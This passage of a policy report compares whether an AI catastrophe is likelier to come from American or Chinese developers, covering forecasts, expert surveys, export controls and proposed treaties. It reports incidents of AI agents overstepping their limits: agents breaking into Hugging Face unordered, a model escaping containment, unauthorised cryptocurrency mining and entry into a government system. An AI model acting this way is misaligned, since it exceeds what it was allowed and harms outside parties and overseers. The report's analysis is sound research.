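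Renting chips abroad is much easier than stealing weights, and often legal. Renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, would cost a developer about $43 million. At a third of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than the 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Luong gives for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the Chinese model with the most training compute in a comparison for 2025. Once the developer has copied the finished weights home, a foreign government can no longer shut the model down.

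Gomes cites a count of 30 countries whose public cloud services offer suitable chips, so a developer turned away in one country may be able to rent them in another. US limits, tightened in November 2026, cover Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, but they depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, and a company registered in Singapore or Malaysia may be renting for somebody else.

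### Whether open release makes the world safer

Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders too. Hugging Face, for instance, used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. UK AISI acknowledges that organisations can run open models without sending data to the developer, and that nobody can change or withdraw a model they rely on. Some safety research, including part of UK AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

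Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that banning open models without offering an alternative would push people towards services that nobody supervises. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so open weights are one of the few ways they can have AI under their own control. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. That is good evidence that office workers ignore bans, but little evidence about whether a ban would hinder someone planning a biological attack.

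Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the opposing case in *Import AI 465*. He expects open models to bring large benefits, but points out that most safety policy relies on a few companies controlling who uses their models. Open release removes that control. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if governments agree with him, but UK AISI, which has no commercial stake, also warns that the risk is irreversible.

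Scrutiny helps less when nobody can act on what it finds. Researchers who discover a dangerous ability in a closed model can ask its developer to block it that day. With an open model, they can only warn potential victims, who then need time to protect themselves. For many software flaws they can do so, because the model that finds a flaw can also help write the patch, so the case for openness is fairly strong there. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months even when researchers know what they are looking for.

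## Forecasts, surveys and the arguments of those who rank the countries

Forecasters have given probabilities for which company will build the first *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. Expert panels have estimated how likely AI is to cause a disaster, but their reports include no question about which country's AI would be responsible. Anyone who ranks countries by danger therefore has to argue from other evidence.

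### Who will build AGI first

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) combines volunteers' predictions on a forecasting website. More recent figures appear beside a related Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, whose answer was no.

| Developer | 2025 (61 forecasters) | First half of 2026 (78 forecasters) |
|---|---|---|
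| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 26.4% |
| Everyone else | 26.0% | 18.9% |

No Chinese developer is among the top three. Chinese developers together had at most 18.9% in 2026, and probably much less, because that share also covers xAI, Meta and every other developer. The United States comes first even if Google DeepMind counts as British, since OpenAI and Anthropic together have 48%.

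Play-money markets also favour American companies. The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two of them on the site Manifold. In *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, traders gave a Chinese company a 3% chance of being ahead. The market's creator was to pick the winner by personal judgement, based mainly on models the creator could use, so the 3% is weak evidence about China's long-term chances.

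Few forecasters expect a government to develop AGI first. Another play-money market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, gave governments a 9% chance. Metaculus forecasters gave a government project an 11% chance of developing the first AGI and a for-profit company an 87% chance.

Today's lead matters less if AGI is a long way off. Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI system around November 2030, when the current leaders could easily still be ahead. Experts on another panel expect to wait much longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts, along with forecasters who have strong track records and members of the public. The institute sets a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based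 occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought such a system 80% likely before 2100 and, if it comes by then, expected it around 2050. That would give China 24 years to solve its chip shortage, which is longer than OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has existed.

### Why the first to build may not be the first to cause a catastrophe

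AI can do great harm before anyone builds AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the same panel's median expert saw a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The panel gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, about 15 years before its median date for AGI. The event could fall far short of a catastrophe, but many developers will be able to build the systems most likely to cause it.

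Even if only AGI were dangerous, the first developer would be the only source of risk only until another developer built it too. Suppose an American company builds AGI and a Chinese company follows eight months later. To use invented numbers, the American system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and the Chinese system has a 0.3% chance. A year after the American system appears, each country has added about 1.2 percentage points of risk (12 × 0.1 and 4 × 0.3). After that, the Chinese total is higher, even though the American company built AGI first.

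The forecasts are therefore mainly evidence about the first of the three factors, a country's chance of building a dangerous system, and not about safeguards or containment.

### What expert panels have predicted about disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances.

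| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel estimated that rapid progress would make the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk rises because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one on this scale occurred. If the panel is right about speed, the country that sets the pace affects the danger from every other country's systems as well as its own.

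For smaller disasters, the panel most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military AI. It expected transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

National security specialists put deliberate misuse first. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. When asked to rank the top three AI threats to American national security, 72% included "adversarial misuse", such as biological or cyber weapons made with AI. The wording may partly explain the difference, because a question about adversaries and threats to the United States directs attention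 abroad. Chinese officials answering the equivalent question would probably think of America.

The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Most put the chance that AI will kill more than 10 million people before 2050 at 1% to 5%, though about a quarter put it at 10% or more.

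These answers imply strong confidence that losses of control can be contained. Someone who gives 33% for loss of control and 3% for a catastrophe thinks that at most about one loss of control in eleven will kill 10 million people. The implied share is even smaller because the second question covers a longer period and includes misuse. Yet 59% of the specialists named slow response as one of the biggest gaps in America's defences. When asked whether operators could detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits and restore safe behaviour, 26% thought this difficult or impossible and 48% said it would depend on how the system was set up. The answers may be compatible if "outside human control" includes small incidents like those of July 2026.

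Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and recruited through professional contacts rather than at random, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. All participants were based in the United States.

A third survey casts doubt on whether frontier AI will still be a contest between two countries in ten years. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from foreign policy experts. By 2035, 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to build frontier AI, while 46% expected only two or three. Few answers fell in between. Brandt and Segal suggest in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that those who expected dozens foresee breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper, while those who expected two or three think progress will keep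 requiring more computing power. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with only 32% of those aged 65 or over.

If the 54% are right, a ranking of the United States against China could soon be out of date. None of the three surveys reports a question about which country a catastrophe would come from, and in the last two, most answers to such a question would have come from Americans. Of the respondents who told Brandt and Segal where they were based, 84% were in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific.

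### The case that the danger is mainly American

People who think the United States is the more likely source of a catastrophe point to its lead in AI. They argue that a new dangerous ability will probably appear there first, and that American companies have the most opportunities to lose control of an agent because they run the most agents. Some Chinese observers also think the American lead is wide. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". The quotation appears in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China.

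American officials have also chosen speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI could soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it.

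Most of the known incidents involved American models, which seems to support this case. But *WIRED* reported in August 2026 that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also escaped containment.

This argument is strong on the first factor but leaves out the other two, safeguards and containment. It is most convincing for the next year or two, while only American systems have the most dangerous abilities.

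### The case that the danger is mainly Chinese

Some people blame Chinese companies' weaker safeguards, and others blame the Chinese state. Anthropic emphasises the safeguards in its essay, reporting that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. An outside assessment from April 2026 also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was much less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests about such weapons, which is direct evidence about the models, unlike the lack of published results.

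In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one participant argues that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to hear about near misses and reckless decisions. Voters, courts, journalists and nonprofits can press an American government to act responsibly, while the Chinese Communist Party faces much less resistance. Another participant thinks that before comparing the two countries' leaders, people should ask whether each country's developers are likely to build an AI they can control. On that question, this participant found far less public discussion of superintelligence in China.

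One participant in the same discussion replied that the top developers publish little wherever they are, so the two countries may be equally opaque. That goes too far, given what American whistleblowers, lawsuits and outside testers have revealed, but it is a fair warning against assuming that democracies know what their companies are doing.

At an event before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued that open-source AI was the best protection against harm because everyone could see how it worked and help to improve it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied that criminals could use it too, although he accepted that openness made problems easier to find. Fu's point is strongest for the risk of losing control of AI, and Bengio's for the risk of misuse.

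Political systems may also change. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought there was about a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. Only China and Russia are authoritarian now, so two of the other eight, all democracies today, would have to become authoritarian. People whose argument relies on American checks and balances are assuming that those checks will survive AI.

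The case against China covers safeguards and, through the argument about secrecy, containment. It leaves out the first factor, even though China's developers may take longer to build the most dangerous systems. The argument about the state also tends to cover only the ways authoritarian rule makes containment harder, although a government determined to stay in power has a strong motive to stop an AI that might threaten it.

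### Anthropic's argument for a longer American lead

Anthropic's May 2026 essay describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead because the United States has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres and made distillation much harder. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by using AI more widely in its economy and armed forces.

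The essay gives reasons for preferring a world in which the United States is far ahead. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese state could have been the first to use it to break into American infrastructure. In a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will go better if the United States has a large lead.

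The size of the possible American lead depends partly on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. In an interview for Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months and said it could be around 18 months without distillation. This is Anthropic's estimate of how much its rivals have copied from it and other American companies.

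Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. That doesn't make it wrong, but its use of Chinese sources deserves some scepticism. The essay quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge", and presents this as a frank admission that the controls work. It suggests that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy, but executives who want more chips also have a reason to exaggerate their effect.

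A large part of the essay is about its main concern, that AI will let the Chinese Communist Party repress people on an unprecedented scale. That would be terrible, but people would still be in control, so it would count as a catastrophe as defined here only if it also led to mass death.

Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk depends on how American developers would use a longer lead. The table extends the invented example above to the three years after the first American AGI. The American system is dangerous for all 36 months. The Chinese one is dangerous for 28 months if it arrives eight months later, and for 18 months if it arrives 18 months later. The totals add up the monthly risks, which makes them slightly too high.

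| Invented case | American risk | Chinese risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-month lead | 3.6% | 8.4% | 12.0% |
| 18-month lead, American developers equally careful | 3.6% | 5.4% | 9.0% |
| 18-month lead, American monthly risk halves | 1.8% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 18-month lead, American monthly risk doubles | 7.2% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

A longer American lead reduces the total risk if American developers stay as careful as before, and reduces it further if they use the extra time for safety. But if they double their monthly risk to gain that lead, the total risk is slightly higher than with the shorter lead. Anthropic expects a longer lead to reduce competitive pressure. Models of racing give a reason to doubt this, because the leader's closest rival may be another American company.

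The essay discusses Chinese safeguards at length but doesn't estimate the chance that American safeguards will fail, which its case requires. If METR is right that Anthropic's own models pose a low risk mainly because their capabilities are limited, a policy that speeds up American developers would weaken that protection.

### The case against ranking countries

Some people reject the comparison between countries because they think nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than humans. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that if this problem can't be solved, it doesn't matter which country builds the system that kills everyone.

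If this position is right, safeguards and containment would almost certainly fail in every country. Of the three factors, only the chance of building such a system would then differ between countries. The United States would still rank first, but the ranking would be a poor guide to policy, because moving the project to a more careful country wouldn't help. The only useful measure would be to stop anyone from building it.

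Others think the danger comes from competition between countries. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, China's vice premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition would turn AI into a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. He also compared safety measures to the brakes a driver needs to accelerate with confidence. His government has an interest in saying this, because a slower race would give China time to catch up, but many Americans share the concern. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54% of the specialists expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected AI to reduce it.

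If competition with China led an American company to test less, a resulting disaster would count as American, although it might not have happened without the Chinese rival. But safeguards can still differ in strength despite the race. Two companies facing the same rival can test their models very differently, and a country can change its own laws without waiting for the other to agree. The argument that blames the race leaves out those differences in the second factor, as well as differences in containment, such as whether a developer can recall its model.

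The case against ranking countries is most convincing for the risk of losing control of a system far more capable than today's, since no developer has shown that it could control one. Tests have already found large differences in how often existing models help people who want to cause harm, so the case is least convincing for misuse of those models.

One of the specialists thought the contest between American and Chinese frontier models could distract from a more important one, over "which models become the default infrastructure for third-country governments". If an American or Chinese model ran hospitals, power grids and ministries in dozens of other countries, its failure could do enormous damage there even if the model were well behind the frontier. A ranking by developer would not show which countries were most exposed to such a failure.

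## What the distribution implies for international coordination

A country whose hospitals and power grids run on foreign AI models depends on safety decisions made elsewhere, mostly in the United States or China. An agreement between those two governments could cover most frontier AI development. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the two countries together have about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022, and they made roughly nine-tenths of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. By comparison, they produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

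The other 18% is still a lot of compute. Applied to the world total at the end of 2025, it comes to 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than 40 times as much as Huawei has at Horinger, which could itself train a powerful model. American companies own much of this foreign compute, so the US government has some influence over part of it.

A two-country agreement also couldn't recall weights that developers have already published, and new developers would need less compute each year to match existing models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which 1,000 H100s could perform in roughly five months. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could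 therefore affect where a dangerous ability first appears much more than where it later spreads.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Shortly before the Washington summit, officials discussed AI during a round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade-talks arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.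 Trump played down expectations, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

The summit still produced a regular dialogue and a plan for a channel that either government could use to warn the other about an AI incident. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two official statements side by side. The table adds what each government reported in November.

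| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agenda | Testing before deployment, human oversight | Risks and benefits, with no detailed list |
| Shenzhen meeting | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | Coordination on safety risks and human control of AI |

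Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence," a term researchers normally reserve for systems far more capable than people. An official who read "SI incident" in the researchers' sense could conclude that none had happened yet.

The November round of the dialogue may not have taken place. On 17 November the governments still hadn't announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the round as planned for that month. By early December it was not publicly known to have happened. Officials may have met in private, or the governments may count their presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the round.

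BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a firmer agreement, which he first applied to "any military decisions" and then to major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is much weaker, because a commander could approve an operation and leave thousands of smaller decisions within it to software. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no military pledge.

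The warning channel is the most concrete part of the plan, but its rules are missing. After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what a warning would contain. Two months later, EconoTimes found that the public still didn't know who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

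The known incidents show how hard it is to choose a threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, so an alert limited to threats to China's national security would probably not have covered the attack. Chinese officials would still have had good reason to want to know that about 700 agents had joined an attack nobody ordered. A lower threshold would have covered it, but would also have required the US government to tell its main rival about a weakness at a leading American developer before the company had finished fixing it.

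Governments can also tell each other only about incidents they know of. OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and in China, ROME's developers disclosed its cryptocurrency mining in a technical paper. A hotline between governments would have been useless in either case until the company told its own government, so hotlines depend on national reporting rules, which differ widely.

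A purely American-Chinese channel also leaves out all other countries. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. With only that channel in place, the Chinese government might learn of such an incident before the Australian government did.

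A crisis channel works only if the other side answers. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The September summit included a plan to improve crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That could help, but the AI talks began as a branch of the trade talks, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

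The two governments also want different outcomes from the talks. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson wants the United Nations to be the main channel, with talks with the United States alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

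The US and Chinese governments could take a modest next step by agreeing on a list of pre-release tests, which wouldn't require showing each other any weights. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Abiri also thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Pre-release tests would help most against misuse of released models and do little about systems that a company uses only internally.

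### Export controls to preserve a lead

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. Bessent saw no conflict with the talks. He told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

Export controls are meant to improve safety in four steps. They reduce how many advanced chips Chinese developers can use, Chinese progress slows, the American lead grows, and American developers use the extra months to test their systems and improve their safeguards. The last step is the weakest because an export rule limits what Nvidia may sell abroad but doesn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to use the extra time for safety. The models of racing suggest that a company with a close domestic rival may not slow down at all.

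Restricting China's access to chips rests on the belief that the danger comes mainly from China, or from a close race with it. If the first catastrophe is more likely to begin inside an American company, a chip shortage in China won't prevent it. The restrictions could make matters worse if American companies use their lead to argue for lighter regulation.

Even then, the controls would have the one benefit of giving defenders more time to repair vulnerable systems. In the earlier example, 26% of these systems were still vulnerable when the open-weight Chinese model arrived after six months. If chip shortages delayed its arrival to 12 months, the figure would be 7% (0.8¹²). A delay helps defenders against misuse wherever the ability first appeared, provided that somebody gives them early access to it.

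But chip controls could also make a later agreement harder. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy and was trying to build its own supply. Outsiders can follow Nvidia's sales through company accounts and customs records. They know much less about chips China makes, and least about smuggled ones. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but it would give up some of the lead it introduced the controls to protect.

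### A treaty limiting training

People who think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system usually want governments to stop anyone from building one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes how a coalition led by the United States and China might do this. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring.

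The limit is as low as sixteen chips because of how long 10²⁴ operations would take. At a third of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10²⁴ operations take about 35,000 chip-days. Sixteen chips would need six years, long enough for inspectors to have a good chance of noticing, whereas a thousand chips would need only five weeks.

Verification would start with the chips, because a few factories make them. Inspectors would record each chip as it left the factory, follow it to a registered data centre and check what it was used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The owner would later have to show that each snapshot came from a declared training run.

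Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a country secretly used a fraction *f* of its registered chips for a banned run, the chance of catching it by examining *n* chips at random would be

**P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Suppose the country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for the banned run. Checking 300 chips would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000, assuming the snapshots can't be faked.

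The weakest step is finding unregistered chips. Epoch AI's high estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times its low estimate. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the treaty's limit in less than four days. The same cluster would need almost a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would have much longer to catch a country trying to train a model at today's frontier.

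A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improved, because developers could get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that would make training more efficient. Such research would be much harder to police than data centres, because researchers can test some ideas on a handful of chips. Governments would also have to decide which scientific papers people may write.

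The proposed treaty would restrict American and Chinese developers equally, so it would work about as well if the belief that the danger is American turned out to be wrong. Its usefulness depends on the danger coming mainly from larger training runs. If a catastrophe is more likely to come from someone misusing an existing model, the treaty would be too late to prevent it.

It is also the furthest from what either government now supports. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi favours international rules, but China's policy of spreading AI through its whole economy would be hard to reconcile with a ban on training anything as large as its current models.

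### An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed a less drastic arrangement in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, for AI projects above some threshold of capability or compute. The new body could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models.

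Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. That arrangement suits a world where the main worry is that more countries will get the bomb. An AI treaty copied from it would give inspectors full access to data centres in Seoul and Abu Dhabi, but only as much access in California and Inner Mongolia as the American and Chinese governments chose to allow.

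An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would rest on the assumption that the main danger comes from countries new to building advanced AI. If the danger comes instead from the United States and China, which already lead, the agency would help only if both agreed to stricter inspections than they accept at their nuclear sites. Even then, enforcement would be the weakest step, because an agency like the IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

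AI models are also much harder to track than nuclear material. Anyone can copy Kimi K3's weights as often as they like, whereas a country can't copy the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Even with nuclear material, inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Governments later gave the agency wider powers, but each country had to accept them separately.

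*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system meant to avoid the Security Council. An international body would certify whether a country's regulations met a common standard, much as aviation authorities check one another's safety oversight. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Such a ban would be very costly for a small country, but it would put far less pressure on the United States and China because they have large home markets and many trading partners. The proposal also excludes military AI.

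### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Deterrence, unlike inspection, doesn't depend on consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. If one state tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. Since every state would expect this, none would try.

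Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this situation largely exists already, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack, keeping data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. Katzke and Futerman also concluded that a state about to lose a race would have reason to attack, but they took this as an argument against racing, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the threat of attack part of its plan.

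A government would attack if

**q × L > C**

where *q* is its estimate of the chance that the rival's project will lead to domination or disaster, *L* is how bad that would be and *C* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. The proposal depends above all on a good estimate of *q*. Suppose 2% of very large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and a spy agency raises the alarm about 80% of those and 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 projects, it would flag 16 real bids and 98 harmless ones, so an alarm would be right only 14% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real whenever bids for dominance are rare and look like ordinary commercial projects.

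Waiting for better evidence is risky because, once a model is trained, its developer can copy the weights to other sites, and destroying the original data centre then achieves little. A government worried about this would want to attack early, when it had the least evidence.

The threat is supposed to work in both directions, so it doesn't depend on whether the danger is American or Chinese. But it assumes the danger comes from a deliberate national project that foreigners can recognise, and most of the evidence so far points to other kinds of failure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outsiders during routine tests, which no foreign spy agency would have had a reason to sabotage beforehand. Bombing also can't eliminate an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

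Training AI systems abroad also complicates coordination. If OpenAI used Stargate UAE to train a system that China feared, China would have to attack a site in Abu Dhabi to stop an American company. The UAE would then suffer for a decision its government might not have made.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and companies could pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to measure capability.

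Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, then

**perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)**

A model that always gives the right token a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it changes smoothly as models get larger, so a company can roughly predict a new model's perplexity before training it, though predicting whether the model will pass a hacking test is much harder.

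Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's perplexity figures and an offer to work together. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a perplexity limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A model trained this way can become far better at hacking or running experiments without predicting ordinary text any better. A company at the limit would therefore have a reason to put its remaining effort into the training most likely to produce capable agents.

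The point at which AI overtakes people on perplexity also can't serve as a danger threshold. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody considered dangerous. The companies would need another way to decide what level of danger each perplexity corresponds to. They would also need to test every model on the same unpublished text and adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

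Anyone with enough hardware can calculate the perplexity of an open-weight model. Outsiders usually can't calculate it for a closed model, because the developer doesn't let them see all the probabilities. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so a limit based on perplexity would be easier to check for the Chinese models, even though people usually assume the United States is more transparent.

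The proposal rests on the belief that the danger comes from whoever is advancing the frontier, currently American companies. If so, a limit that all of them accept could greatly reduce the danger. In Gan's model, a common rule reduced the risk far more than restraint by one company. If the greater danger is a Chinese model with weak safeguards some months behind the frontier, the limits would not reduce it until Chinese developers reached them, and then only if those developers had joined the agreement. An American company that stopped at a limit while Moonshot kept going would also face strong pressure to resume.

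Before a company passes a limit, someone has to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, which may be harder than measuring capability. If companies judge their own safeguards, the arrangement would resemble the pause pledges that Anthropic and others have weakened. METR staff or government testers could judge them instead, but they would need the power to stop a company from passing the limit.

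### What other countries can do

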